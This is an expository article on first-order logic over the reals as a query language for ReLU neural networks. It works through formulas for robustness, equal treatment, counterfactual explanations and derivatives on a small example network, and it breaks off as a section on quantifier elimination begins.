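# First-order logic over the reals as a query language for neural networks and other black-box functions

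## The language: real arithmetic, quantifiers and a symbol for the function

First-order logic over the reals, or FO(R), is a formal language for statements about real numbers. It has symbols for addition, multiplication, order, 0 and 1, together with the logical words "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". FO(R, F) adds a symbol F for a function on the real numbers. Database theorists have proposed FO(R, F) as a query language for neural networks. In this use, F stands for the function that a trained network computes, a formula expresses a question about that function, and an algorithm works out the answer.

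People ordinarily use a trained network by running it. A bank whose network scores loan applications enters one applicant's figures and gets one score. But the bank might also want to know whether any applicant with an income above 100,000 scores below the threshold for a loan, or whether the score ever falls when income rises and everything else stays the same. These questions concern infinitely many inputs, and trial runs settle them only if one turns up an offending case. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) compares the situation with a table of employees and salaries, where one can look up Anne's salary but can also ask how many salaries are lower than hers, or whether any two employees earn the same. In machine learning, "querying" a model usually means only the looking-up. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) adds that existing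 explanation methods each give one fixed type of answer, whereas a query language lets a person ask a question about a particular model and refine it after seeing the result.

The approach comes from database research of the 1990s. Van den Bussche (2016), in *Constraint databases*, traces it to Paris Kanellakis's 1988 visit to an IBM research centre, where a group was working on programming languages that solve inequalities as they run. Two years later, Kanellakis, Gabriel Kuper and Peter Revesz presented a database model built on the same idea. Their longer account, *Constraint Query Languages* (1992), replaces the row of a table with a conjunction of constraints, such as polynomial inequalities over the reals. A finite database can then represent an infinite set, such as a region on a map, by storing a formula that defines it. *Query Languages for Neural Networks*, by Martin Grohe, Christoph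 Standke, Juno Steegmans and Jan Van den Bussche, replaces the region with the function of a neural network. It was released as a preprint in 2024 and published at the database theory conference ICDT in 2025.

### Terms and formulas

FO(R) has a two-line grammar. The first line generates terms, which denote numbers, and the second generates formulas, which are true or false.

```
t  ::=  x  |  0  |  1  |  t + t  |  t · t
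φ  ::=  t = t  |  t < t  |  ¬φ  |  φ ∧ φ  |  φ ∨ φ  |  φ → φ  |  ∃x φ  |  ∀x φ
```

Here x is any variable, and the vertical bars separate the ways to build an expression. A comparison of two terms is an atomic formula. The connectives ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", and the quantifiers ∃x and ∀x mean "there is a real number x such that" and "for every real number x". The logic is first-order because its quantifiers range over single numbers. It has no variables for sets of numbers or for functions.

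A quantifier binds its variable, and a variable that no quantifier binds is free. In ∃y (y · y = x), the variable y is bound and x is free. The formula has no truth value until x has a value. It is true for x = 2 and false for x = −1, and it defines the set of non-negative numbers, the values of x that make it true. A formula without free variables is called a sentence and is either true or false. The sentence ∀x ∃y (y · y = x) is false because −1 has no real square root.

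The result of a formula depends on what its variables range over, as well as on its symbols. Libkin (2006), in *Embedded Finite Models and Constraint Databases*, gives the example of a formula for "x² belongs to the set S". If x ranges over the reals, the formula returns both square roots of every positive number in S, but if x ranges over the integers, it returns only the roots that are integers. In FO(R) every variable ranges over all the reals, including numbers that do not occur in any data set.

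Small as the vocabulary is, definitions extend it a good way. The equation z = s − t is shorthand for z + t = s, and s ≤ t for s < t ∨ s = t. The fraction 2/3 is the only x with x + x + x = 1 + 1, so a formula that mentions 2/3 is shorthand for a longer one beginning "there is an x with x + x + x = 1 + 1 and …". Every rational number has a definition of this kind, and so does every algebraic number, meaning a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients: √2 is the only positive x with x · x = 1 + 1. The number π is not algebraic and has no definition in FO(R), though a user can still supply it as a value for a free variable. Absolute value and maximum need an "or":

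- u = |t| abbreviates u ≥ 0 ∧ (u = t ∨ u = −t);
- u = max(s, t) abbreviates s ≤ u ∧ t ≤ u ∧ (u = s ∨ u = t).

Although these abbreviations are harmless on paper, they can require a lot of computation. Grohe and colleagues point out that the disjunctions may make a formula much longer when an algorithm rewrites it as a list of alternative cases. For example, twenty independent maxima of two terms each produce about a million combinations.

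### The symbol F and what it stands for

FO(R, F) adds one clause to the first line of the grammar: if t₁, …, t_m are terms, then F(t₁, …, t_m) is a term, where m is the number of inputs. Such a term can appear wherever a number can. For example, F(x) + 1 and F(x) · F(y) are terms, and so is F(F(x)) when m = 1.

The symbol F has no fixed meaning. A formula gets its meaning from a structure, which consists of a domain for the variables to range over and an interpretation for each symbol. The R in FO(R) names the structure whose domain is the set of real numbers and whose arithmetical symbols have their usual meaning. To evaluate a formula that contains F, one adds a function f from R^m to R as the interpretation of F and keeps the other interpretations the same. Logicians call the result an expansion of R and write it (R, f). To determine whether a formula is true in (R, f), one computes the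 terms, using f wherever F occurs, then compares them, and then combines the results by the truth tables of the connectives. A formula ∃x φ is true if φ is true for at least one real value of x, and ∀x φ is true if φ is true for every real value of x.

Because the formula contains F and not f, the same formula applies to every function with the right number of inputs. A sample sentence that Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026) use in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* shows this. It expresses that a function of one input tends to minus infinity as its input grows:

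∀u (u < 0 → ∃v (v > 0 ∧ ∀x (x > v → F(x) < u)))

The sentence means that for every level u, however low, there is a point v beyond which the function stays below u. It is true when F stands for f(x) = −x, because for any u we can choose v = −u, and every x beyond v then satisfies −x < u. It is false when F stands for f(x) = x², because a square is never below −1. The choice of v may depend on u because ∃v comes after ∀u. If these two quantifiers were swapped, a single v would have to work for every u, which is impossible for any function.

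### ReLU networks and a running example

f can be any function, but most results about FO(R, F) as a query language concern functions that ReLU networks compute. A feedforward neural network is an acyclic graph of units, with a weight on every connection and a constant, the bias, on every unit except the inputs. Each hidden unit multiplies each value it receives by the weight on that connection, adds the products and its bias, and applies the rectified linear unit ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to the sum. Output units compute their sums the same way but don't apply ReLU.

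A very small network is enough for most illustrations. It has one input, two hidden units and one output, and it computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Both hidden units receive x with weight 1, and their biases are 0 and −1. The output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. For x ≤ 0, both hidden units output 0, so f(x) = 0. For x between 0 and 1, only the first is active, so f(x) = x. For x ≥ 1, both are active, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

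The limit sentence above is false on this network. Take u = −1: f(x) would have to lie below −1 for all large x, and f is never negative. A formula with a free variable gives a more interesting computation:

∃y (F(x) < F(y))

It is true of an input x if some other input y gives a larger output. The largest value of f is 1, which f takes at every input from 1 on, so no y gives a larger output when x ≥ 1. If x < 1, then f(x) < 1, and y = 1 gives a larger output. The answer is therefore the set of all x with x < 1, and this description contains neither F nor a quantifier. The language is usable for queries because an algorithm can always find such a description for ReLU networks.

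ReLU networks compute exactly the piecewise linear functions. A function from R^m to R is piecewise linear if it is continuous and finitely many polyhedra (regions with flat sides) cover R^m, with the function affine (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) on each. The example has three pieces: the half-line up to 0, the interval from 0 to 1, and the half-line from 1. Every ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function because weighted sums and maxima of piecewise linear functions are also piecewise linear. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved the converse, that every piecewise linear function of m inputs can be computed by a ReLU network with at most ⌈log₂(m + 1)⌉ hidden layers. Their proof uses an earlier theorem that every such function is a sum of terms, each plus or minus the maximum of at most m + 1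 affine functions. A network can compute the maximum of two numbers as max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the maximum of a longer list by repeatedly pairing the numbers and keeping the larger of each pair.

Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers suffice for every piecewise linear function, whatever the number of inputs, so the logarithm is unnecessary. One hidden layer is not enough, because it cannot compute the maximum of three numbers. The theorem does not limit the network's size, which may be enormous. Arora and colleagues had already constructed, for every k, functions that a network with k² hidden layers can compute with k³ hidden units, but that a network with k hidden layers needs at least ½k^(k+1) − 1 units to compute. For k = 5, the deeper network uses 125 units and the shallower one needs more than 7,800.

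An FO(R, F) query about a ReLU network is a query about the piecewise linear function the network computes, so the answer is the same for any network that computes that function, whatever its depth.

### From formulas to queries

A query is a formula evaluated on a function. If the formula is a sentence, the answer is true or false. If it has free variables, the answer is the set of values that make it true. In applications, the user often fixes some of the free variables beforehand, for example one applicant's figures or a tolerance, and these are the query's parameters. In their 2026 paper, Grohe and colleagues define a query with k parameters and r results as a relation between networks, k-tuples of real numbers and r-tuples of real numbers. The query is a yes-or-no question when r = 0, and when k = 0 it concerns the network's behaviour as a whole rather than around a given input.

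The simplest query runs the network, and its formula is y = F(z). With z as the parameter and y as the result, z = 1/4 returns y = 1/4 on the example network. The logic does not fix which variable is the parameter. If y is the parameter instead, the same formula returns all inputs that lead to a given output: every z ≥ 1 for y = 1, only z = 1/4 for y = 1/4, and nothing for y = 2. An answer can also consist of pairs. For example, one query that Grohe and colleagues list returns every point b at which the slope of the function changes, together with the slope s immediately to its right. On the example network, the answer is {(0, 1), (1, 0)}.

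A network with n outputs needs n symbols F₁, …, F_n, each with m arguments. If a three-class network assigns each input to the class with the highest output, then F₁(x) > F₂(x) ∧ F₁(x) > F₃(x) defines the inputs it assigns to the first class. Another function symbol G can stand for a second network, so that one formula can compare the two. A relation symbol S can likewise stand for a set of inputs, such as the applicants on file, and ∀x (S(x) → F(x) > 0) then expresses that the output is positive on all of them. The structure becomes (R, f, S). Libkin treats finite relations, as in an ordinary database, separately from infinite relations defined by a formula, as in a constraint database. In a query about a network, S could be a finite test set or an entire region of input space.

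### The linear fragment

Much of the practical interest lies in the linear fragment, FO(R_lin, F), whose formulas multiply variables only by fixed rational numbers. Grohe and colleagues give y = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 7 as an example of a linear equation and y = 5x₁ · x₂ − 3 as a nonlinear one. The same restriction applies to values of F, so 2F(x) − F(y) is allowed but x · F(x) is not. Fixed fractions add no expressive power because repeated addition can replace them. For instance, (2/3)x < y is equivalent to x + x < y + y + y. Both formulas evaluated on the example network above are linear, since neither contains a product.

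A formula can fall outside the fragment although the property it expresses does not. "The function is a straight line" is most naturally ∃a ∃b ∀x (F(x) = a · x + b), which multiplies two variables. For continuous functions of one input, and hence for all ReLU networks with one input, an equivalent linear formula exists:

∀x ∀y (2F((x + y)/2) = F(x) + F(y))

It requires the function's value at every midpoint to be the average of its values at the two ends. The example network violates this for x = 0 and y = 2, where the left side is 2f(1) = 2 and the right side is 0 + 1 = 1.

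The restriction matters most for distances, because many questions about networks concern inputs near a given one. The Manhattan distance between x and a is |x₁ − a₁| + … + |x_m − a_m|, and the max-norm distance is the largest of these absolute differences. Absolute value and maximum have linear definitions, so both distances stay inside the fragment. For example, x is within ε of a in the max norm exactly when −ε < xᵢ − aᵢ ∧ xᵢ − aᵢ < ε for every i. Euclidean distance falls outside the fragment, because the condition (x₁ − a₁)² + … + (x_m − a_m)² < ε² multiplies variables by themselves, and in general no linear formula is equivalent to it. Kuijpers, Kuper and colleagues (2007), in *First-Order Languages Expressing Constructible Spatial Database Queries*, list Euclidean distance among the things that linear queries on spatial databases cannot express. Their example is a query for all cities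 in Belgium more than 100 km from Brussels.

Linear queries cannot express Euclidean distance, but they can use max-norm distance instead, and for some properties the result is the same. Kuijpers and colleagues, for example, give two equivalent queries for the border of a region, one using Euclidean distance and the other using linear inequalities. They are equivalent because every disc around a point contains a square around that point and vice versa, so any notion that depends only on arbitrarily small neighbourhoods is the same under either distance. Limits and continuity are further examples. When the radius ε is fixed, the linear version still gives a one-sided guarantee. The Euclidean ball of radius ε lies inside the max-norm ball of the same radius, so a property that holds throughout the max-norm ball also holds throughout the Euclidean one. Conversely, a property that holds throughout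 the Euclidean ball is guaranteed only on a max-norm ball whose radius is smaller by a factor of √m, where m is the number of inputs. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that factor is 28. Grohe and colleagues judge that linear queries are often expressive enough in practice for both spatial data and neural networks, with the choice of distance as the one caveat.

### Why the language is black-box

FO(R, F) is a black-box language because its formulas can refer only to a network's outputs, with no symbols for its neurons, weights or layers. A query is model-agnostic if it gives the same answer on any two networks that compute the same function. Every query in FO(R, F) is model-agnostic, because if two networks both compute f, they give the same structure (R, f) in which to evaluate the formula.

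The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) describes a network with two hidden layers of one unit each. Its value is 1 − 1 = 0 for x ≤ 0, 1 − (1 − x) = x for x between 0 and 1, and 1 − 0 = 1 for x ≥ 1. The example network computes the same ramp function, so no formula of FO(R, F) distinguishes the two networks. The question "Does the network have more than one hidden layer?" does distinguish them, so it is not a model-agnostic query. Grohe and colleagues mention pruning as a more useful example, where the task is to find neurons with a negligible influence on the function. Such questions need a language with access to neurons and weights, such as FO(SUM), a logic close to the database language SQL.

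"Black-box" describes what a formula can mention, not how the answer is computed. The procedures for evaluating these queries start from a complete description of f, which for a ReLU network means its weights. A user who can only submit inputs and observe outputs knows much less about f, since finitely many observations leave it undetermined at all other inputs.

Some queries depend only on the function and still have no formula in FO(R, F), so the converse of the model-agnostic property fails. Grohe and colleagues therefore present the language mainly as a benchmark for what a query language for networks should be able to express, and less as something to implement as it stands. Judging how good a benchmark it is, and how much of it is usable, takes several kinds of evidence. Explicit formulas show that the language can express a given notion from interpretability or verification, and proofs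 of inexpressibility show that it cannot express another. Decision procedures show that a computer can answer the queries for some classes of functions, while undecidability proofs and arguments about sampling identify classes for which it cannot. Hardness proofs help show how much computation an answer requires, translations whether a different query language could express the same queries, and measurements of existing solvers what is feasible for networks of realistic size.

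## Properties of a network written as formulas

Showing that FO(R, F) can express a property means writing a formula that is true exactly when the property holds. Grohe and colleagues (2026) list tasks from interpretability and verification, including checking robustness, finding a counterfactual explanation and computing a gradient. They note that the language can express every task on the list except computing the Shapley value, which measures how much an input feature contributes to an output. Most of the formulas are short. How hard they are to evaluate depends partly on the order of their quantifiers, whether they compare F at two unknown inputs, and whether they multiply variables.

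When F has m inputs, x, y and a below are tuples of m numbers, and ∀x abbreviates m quantifiers. The distance d is the max-norm or Manhattan distance, because both can be expressed in the linear fragment.

### Conditions on every input

A network is robust around an input a if small changes to a barely change the output. Grohe and colleagues write this as

∀x (d(x, a) < ε → |F(x) − F(a)| < δ).

The formula is true when every x closer than ε to a has an output within δ of the output at a. For the example network at a = 1/2 with ε = 1/4, every x in range lies on the sloping piece, where the output equals the input, so the formula is true for δ = 1/4. It is false for δ = 1/8, because x = 0.7 raises the output by 0.2. At a = 2 with ε = 1, the output is 1 throughout the range, so the formula is true for every positive δ.

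Local robustness is a universal query, meaning that its only quantifiers are "for all" and they come before a quantifier-free condition. A single counterexample refutes such a query. Counterexamples to robustness are called adversarial examples. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) defines them by a formula that amounts to the negation of the one above: the input lies within a fixed distance of the given one, and the model's output is noticeably different.

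A second universal query expresses that a feature hardly matters at a given input. For a function of three features, Grohe and colleagues write

∀b′ |F(a, b, c) − F(a, b′, c)| < ε,

which means that replacing the second feature by any other value moves the output by less than ε. The example network has a single feature, and at input 1/2 the formula is true for ε = 0.6 and false for ε = 0.4, since the output can move by as much as 1/2. Quantifying over a, b and c as well turns this into a statement about the whole function. In a 2026 talk, Grohe used the opposite statement, for a network that sets a car's braking intensity from its velocity v and its distance s to an obstruction. The velocity has a noticeable effect if ∃v ∃v′ ∃s |F(v, s) − F(v′, s)| > ε.

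If the feature is a protected one, such as race, the same pattern expresses equal treatment. Let p be the protected feature and x the remaining ones:

∀x ∀p ∀p′ F(x, p) = F(x, p′).

Two applicants who differ only in p then always get the same score. If only the decision must match, and the bank approves scores of at least 0.9, the condition becomes F(x, p) ≥ 0.9 → F(x, p′) ≥ 0.9. One implication is enough because p and p′ range over the same values. Suppose the example network gets a second input p, coded 0 or 1, with the same weight as x, so that it computes f(x + p). At x = 0 the output is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, so the formula is false. For every x ≥ 1 the outputs agree, so a test set with only such applicants would not reveal the difference.

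Monotonicity answers the bank's question whether a score ever falls when income rises and everything else stays the same. With income as the first feature and z for the others, the formula is

∀x ∀y ∀z (x ≤ y → F(x, z) ≤ F(y, z)).

The example network, which has no other features, satisfies it because the ramp never goes down. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change anywhere. For the bound 2, it is

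∀x ∀y |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ 2 · d(x, y).

The example network satisfies this formula, and also the version with 1 in place of 2. It does not satisfy the version with 1/2, because it maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. A bound of 2 also implies local robustness around every input, with δ = 2ε. The formula is linear only because 2 is a constant. Replacing 2 with a variable L lets the query return the valid bounds, but the formula is then no longer linear, because L · d(x, y) multiplies variables.

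In the two formulas for robustness around a given point, the user chooses a, so F(a) is a known number. The formulas for equal treatment, monotonicity and the Lipschitz bound compare F at two unknown inputs, which matters for solvers built to check one run of a network at a time.

### Queries that return inputs

The inputs with the largest output satisfy

∀y F(y) ≤ F(x),

where x is free. On the example network the answer is every x from 1 on. For a ReLU network the answer is empty only if the output has no upper bound, because an affine function that is bounded above on a polyhedron reaches its largest value there. To ask whether a largest output exists, one puts ∃x in front, and the quantifiers then alternate: some x has to work for every y.

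Grohe's braking example includes a safety condition that mentions a maximum: if the velocity is at least 1 and the distance at most 10, the car brakes as hard as it ever does. The language has no operator for the maximum over all inputs, but a second pair of quantifiers does the same work:

∀v ∀s (v ≥ 1 ∧ s ≤ 10 → ∀v′ ∀s′ F(v′, s′) ≤ F(v, s)).

Moving the inner quantifiers to the front makes this a universal query. The requirement that the intensity is never negative has a simpler formula, ∀v ∀s F(v, s) ≥ 0, which involves only one unknown input.

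Counterfactual explanations also return inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them as a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected. Their example is an applicant whom a bank refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. The applicant learns what would have changed the decision and needs no knowledge of the model's internals. Since many changes might have done so, an ideal counterfactual alters the values as little as possible, an idea they take from philosophers' talk of the "closest possible world". With a score above 0.9 as the desired outcome, Grohe and colleagues write

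F(x) > 0.9 ∧ ∀y (F(y) > 0.9 → d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a)).

The first part requires x to have the desired outcome, and the second requires every other input with that outcome to be at least as far from a. The formula applies F to two inputs but compares each output only with a constant, not with the other output. Wachter and colleagues observe that attacking an image classifier is nearly the same problem, since it involves finding the smallest change to an image that alters its class. The distance at which the class first changes is also the radius within which the classification is robust.

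Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can also be evidence of discrimination. If it changes an applicant's race, and the distance is suitable, the decision on that applicant depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the decision. The equal-treatment formula can show this, because it covers all values of all features. A model can still satisfy the formula and treat groups differently through other features correlated with race. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to work better for detecting systematic bias.

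### Small choices that change the answer

The counterfactual formula above is defective because it returns nothing when F is continuous and the input a does not already have the desired outcome.

Let S be the set of inputs x with F(x) > 0.9. If a lies outside S, no point of S is nearest to a. Because F is continuous, S is open, meaning that it contains all inputs close enough to any of its points. So for any x in S, the point y = x + t(a − x) is also in S if t > 0 is small enough. The distance from y to a is (1 − t) · d(x, a), which is smaller than d(x, a). The argument holds for any distance that comes from a norm, including the Euclidean one.

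On the example network with a = 0, S consists of all x above 0.9. S has no point nearest to a, because 0.905 is closer than 0.91, 0.901 is closer still, and so on. If we write "at least 0.9" in both places, the set includes its boundary and the formula returns x = 0.9. Every nonempty closed set contains a point nearest to a.

This repair changes the question slightly, and sometimes more than slightly. A bank that approves only scores above 0.9 would reject an applicant who followed the advice and reached 0.9 exactly. With a threshold of 1, no input of the example network has an output above the threshold, yet the repaired formula returns x = 1 from a = 0. A user who wants to keep the strict inequality can allow a small tolerance η instead:

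F(x) > 0.9 ∧ ∀y (F(y) > 0.9 → d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a) + η).

From a = 0 this returns every x above 0.9 and up to 0.9 + η, and the formula is still linear.

Existing methods handle the boundary differently. Wachter and colleagues minimise the sum of the distance and a penalty on the squared difference between the output and a target value. The condition that the output equals the target defines a closed set, so the defect does not arise. Because finding the nearest point of an open set is "difficult", *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) counts points on the decision boundary as members of the desired class, a choice it describes as debatable. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019), which also works with logical formulas, uses approximation. Its algorithm repeatedly uses a solver to check whether a counterfactual exists within a given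 distance, halving the interval of possible distances until it reaches a chosen accuracy. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) speaks only of computing an optimal explanation "if one exists".

Grohe and colleagues' formula for the smallest change to one feature has the same defect. They define a feature's contribution as the inverse of the smallest change to it that alters the output significantly. For the first feature, let change(r) abbreviate

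r > 0 ∧ (|F(a₁ − r, a₂, …, a_m) − F(a)| > ε ∨ |F(a₁ + r, a₂, …, a_m) − F(a)| > ε).

The smallest such r satisfies change(r) ∧ ∀r′ (change(r′) → r ≤ r′). On the example network with a = 0 and ε = 1/2, change(r) is true exactly when r > 1/2, so there is no smallest r. This happens for every continuous F, because whenever some r changes the output by more than ε, a slightly smaller r does too. If change(r) instead requires the output to change by at least ε, with ε positive, the smallest r is 1/2 and the contribution is 2. At a = 2, the input has to fall to 1/2 before the output drops by 1/2, so r = 3/2 and the contribution is 2/3. The formula for r is linear, but the equation c · r = 1 that defines the contribution c is not. A user who only wants to rank features can rank them by r.

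A similar slip can occur when the answer is a bound. The most the output can change when the inputs change by at most ε is the smallest δ such that any two inputs within ε of each other have outputs within δ. For the example network and ε = 1/4, it is 1/4. Grohe's slides use the largest such δ instead, but there is no largest, because if some δ has this property, every larger δ has it too.

An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows that the distance and the set of permitted inputs matter at least as much as the inequality signs. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for Black. Then they searched for the nearest input with an average predicted grade. With squared Euclidean distance, the results included races of 0.3 and −0.4, so they restricted race to 0 or 1. For one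 Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the nearest counterfactual was now a white student with an average of 5.3 and a score of 28.9. When they rescaled each feature by its spread in the data, the nearest counterfactual was a white student with an average of 3.4 and a score of 33.4. They preferred a Manhattan distance that divides each feature's difference by its median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. Counterfactuals found with this distance tend to change few features. Formulas that use it can stay linear because the deviations are fixed numbers computed from the data.

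In FO(R, F), a restriction such as x₃ = 0 ∨ x₃ = 1 has to appear twice in the counterfactual formula, once for x and once for y. If it applies only to x, the quantifier ∀y still ranges over students with invalid race values such as 0.3. If one of these students is closer to a than every permitted x, the formula returns nothing.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid the choice of distance. Their conjunctive counterfactual explanation gives new values to some features, keeps the old values of some others, and guarantees a different outcome whatever values the remaining features take. Applied to f(x + p) with both inputs at 0, "raise x to 1" is such an explanation for reaching 0.9:

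∀p (p = 0 ∨ p = 1 → F(1, p) ≥ 0.9).

A strict inequality would cause no problem here. The explanation should change as few features as possible, but it need not be as close as possible to the original input, so the argument about open sets does not apply. In experiments on tree ensembles and ReLU networks, Ignatiev and colleagues found that their explanations generally changed no more features than those of popular methods that return a single point.

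### Limits and derivatives

Notions from calculus need quantifiers that alternate more than once. The output of a function of one input tends to the number l as the input grows if

∀ε (ε > 0 → ∃N ∀x (x > N → |F(x) − l| < ε)).

For every tolerance ε > 0, there is a point N beyond which the output stays within ε of l. The example network has the limit l = 1, and N = 1 works for every ε. The formula is linear and applies F to only one input. For ReLU networks, it is equivalent to the simpler formula ∃N ∀x (x > N → F(x) = l), because a piecewise linear function with one input is affine from some point on, and an affine function has a finite limit only if it is constant. The two formulas can differ for other functions. For example, x/(1 + |x|) tends to 1 but never reaches it.

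The derivative at c is the limit of the quotient (F(x) − F(c))/(x − c) as x approaches c. Grohe and colleagues obtain it by writing out the textbook definition of a limit. But FO(R) has no division, and the quotient has no value at x = c, so a complete formula has to exclude that point and multiply both sides of the inequality by |x − c|. The number l is the derivative at c if

∀ε (ε > 0 → ∃δ (δ > 0 ∧ ∀x (0 < |x − c| ∧ |x − c| < δ → |F(x) − F(c) − l · (x − c)| < ε · |x − c|))).

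At c = 1/2 on the example network, F(x) − F(c) equals x − c for all x close to c, so l = 1 satisfies the formula. No l satisfies it at c = 0, because the condition reduces to |1 − l| < ε just above 0 and to |l| < ε just below 0, and no number satisfies both when ε = 1/2. The gradient of a function with several inputs is defined by one such formula per input, with the other inputs held fixed.

The products l · (x − c) and ε · |x − c| multiply variables by variables, so the formula lies outside the linear fragment. For ReLU networks, some questions about slopes remain linear all the same. The slope at c is 2 if

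∃δ (δ > 0 ∧ ∀x (|x − c| < δ → F(x) − F(c) = 2(x − c))),

and any other fixed rational number can replace the 2. Whether the function has a kink at c is also a linear question. It has none if F(c + h) + F(c − h) = 2F(c) for all sufficiently small h. On the example network at c = 0, the left side is h for small positive h and the right side is 0, so there is a kink. A linear formula can therefore find the points where the slope changes and test for a particular slope, while the formula that returns the slope as a number needs multiplication.

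| Property | Quantifiers | Inputs at which one comparison evaluates F | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | ∀ | one unknown, one given | yes |
| Irrelevance of a feature at an input | ∀ | one unknown, one given | yes |
| Equal treatment | ∀ | two unknown | yes |
| Monotonicity | ∀ | two unknown | yes |
| Fixed Lipschitz bound | ∀ | two unknown | yes |
| Input with the largest output | ∀, or ∃∀ to ask whether it exists | two unknown | yes |
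| Nearest counterfactual | ∀, or ∃∀ to ask whether it exists | one unknown | yes |
| Smallest change to a feature | ∀, or ∃∀ to ask whether it exists | one unknown, one given | yes |
| Limit at infinity | ∀∃∀ | one unknown | yes |
| Derivative at a point | ∀∃∀ | one unknown, one given | no |

### Do explanations need formal definitions?

Robustness and monotonicity are requirements on a function, and few people would object to writing them as formulas. Formalizing explanations is more contentious, because explanations are supposed to help someone understand a decision. Grohe and colleagues consider it important to define the many notions of explanation formally, citing Marques-Silva's *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022). Marques-Silva argues that popular methods often produce logically unsound explanations. For example, the same explanation may fit both a declined loan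 application and an approved one, so the declined applicant cannot learn from it why the bank refused.

A formal definition makes it possible to test such claims. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) examines methods that only sample a model's behaviour and report a set of features as the explanation of a prediction. If the explanation is right, keeping those features fixed should guarantee the prediction, but in the vast majority of cases it did not.

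Marques-Silva's 2024 survey applies the same approach to SHAP, a widely used tool that scores features by Shapley values. In one small decision tree with three features, the output is 1/2 whenever the first feature is 1, including at the input (1, 1, 2). So ∀x₂ ∀x₃ F(1, x₂, x₃) = F(1, 1, 2) is true, with x₂ and x₃ ranging over the values that the features can take. But at that input, the exact SHAP score of the first feature is 0, and the scores of the other two are −0.0625 and −0.25. Fixing the first feature lowers the average output when no other feature is fixed, and raises it when the third is already fixed. These changes cancel out when SHAP averages them, so the score is 0.

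The example only partly supports formal definitions, because SHAP scores have an exact definition too. The error is to read them as showing whether a feature can affect this prediction. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) likewise argues that explanation methods in general describe particular formal aspects of a model and are not wrong for leaving out others. Its main objection to research on explainable AI (XAI) is that many papers offer formalisms and theorems without stating what anyone would use the explanation for.

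Freiesleben and König use counterfactuals as their main example of how purposes conflict. An applicant who wants to know how to get the loan next time can't act on advice to become younger. An applicant who wants to contest the decision may care about age most of all, since age discrimination could be grounds for a complaint. Freiesleben and König also doubt that counterfactuals are the right tool for understanding the model as a whole. Wachter and colleagues had already warned that the closest counterfactual is not always the most helpful, and suggested giving people several different ones.

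A query language can serve both applicants. If age is the first feature, the applicant who wants advice can use

F(x) ≥ 0.9 ∧ x₁ = a₁ ∧ ∀y (F(y) ≥ 0.9 ∧ y₁ = a₁ → d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a)),

and the one who wants to complain can leave out both conditions on age. Dropping the requirement of minimal distance and keeping only F(x) ≥ 0.9 ∧ d(x, a) ≤ r returns all acceptable inputs within reach. Grohe, whose argument for query languages rests on this flexibility, recommended Freiesleben and König's paper to his audience as an "excellent critique". But someone still has to choose the formula, and nothing in the logic indicates whether it suits the applicant's purpose.

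Another of their objections applies directly to quantifiers over the reals. Most explanation methods probe a model at inputs unlike any in its training data, where models that fit the same data equally well disagree. The quantifier ∀x includes all such inputs, even applicants with a negative age. One remedy, mentioned in Marques-Silva's survey, is to infer constraints on realistic inputs from data and compute explanations under those constraints. In FO(R, F) this means writing ∀x (D(x) → …), where the formula D defines the realistic inputs. Defining D is easy for age and income but remains an unsolved problem for images. Wachter and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to images lying slightly outside the space of real ones, and say that reliable counterfactuals for images will not be possible until researchers can characterise that space. The objection is much weaker when the purpose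 is verification. Freiesleben and König accept that debugging and robustness checks benefit from testing a model outside its data.

Even a correct and relevant explanation may be too long to read. Ignatiev and colleagues note that a complete list of nearest counterfactuals can be exponentially large or infinite. Marques-Silva acknowledges that exact explanations can be more than a person can take in, and describes shorter, approximate ones that guarantee the prediction only with high probability. Ignatiev and colleagues grant that interpretability is generally considered subjective, and use brevity as a substitute. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a more sweeping critique, attributes the field's failures to conceptual confusions, including one about causation, and to false assumptions that better implementations would not remove. People who misread formulas of FO(R, F) can fall into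 the confusion about causation. A counterfactual is a fact about f, so it shows an applicant which income would have raised the score, but not whether a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Freiesleben and König separate the question of what counts as an explanation from the question of which explanations are good for a particular person. They assign the first to conceptual analysis and formal tools, and the second to studies with people. Writing out formulas helps with the first question. A formula proves that the language can express the notion it defines, but someone still has to check that this is the notion intended, and the counterfactual formula shows how easily a plausible formula can define the wrong one. The properties listed were also chosen by people looking for examples that work, so the list does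 not show how much the language cannot express, such as Shapley values and integrals. A formula also does not provide a method for evaluating it. Anyone can read the answers off a ramp with three pieces, but a network with thousands of units has far too many pieces for that.

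## How a query is answered by eliminating quantifiers

A single algorithm can answer every FO(R, F) query on every ReLU network. It relies on quantifier elimination, a mechanical procedure that turns any formula of FO(R) into an equivalent formula without quantifiers. The logician Alfred Tarski had found by 1930 that such a procedure exists.

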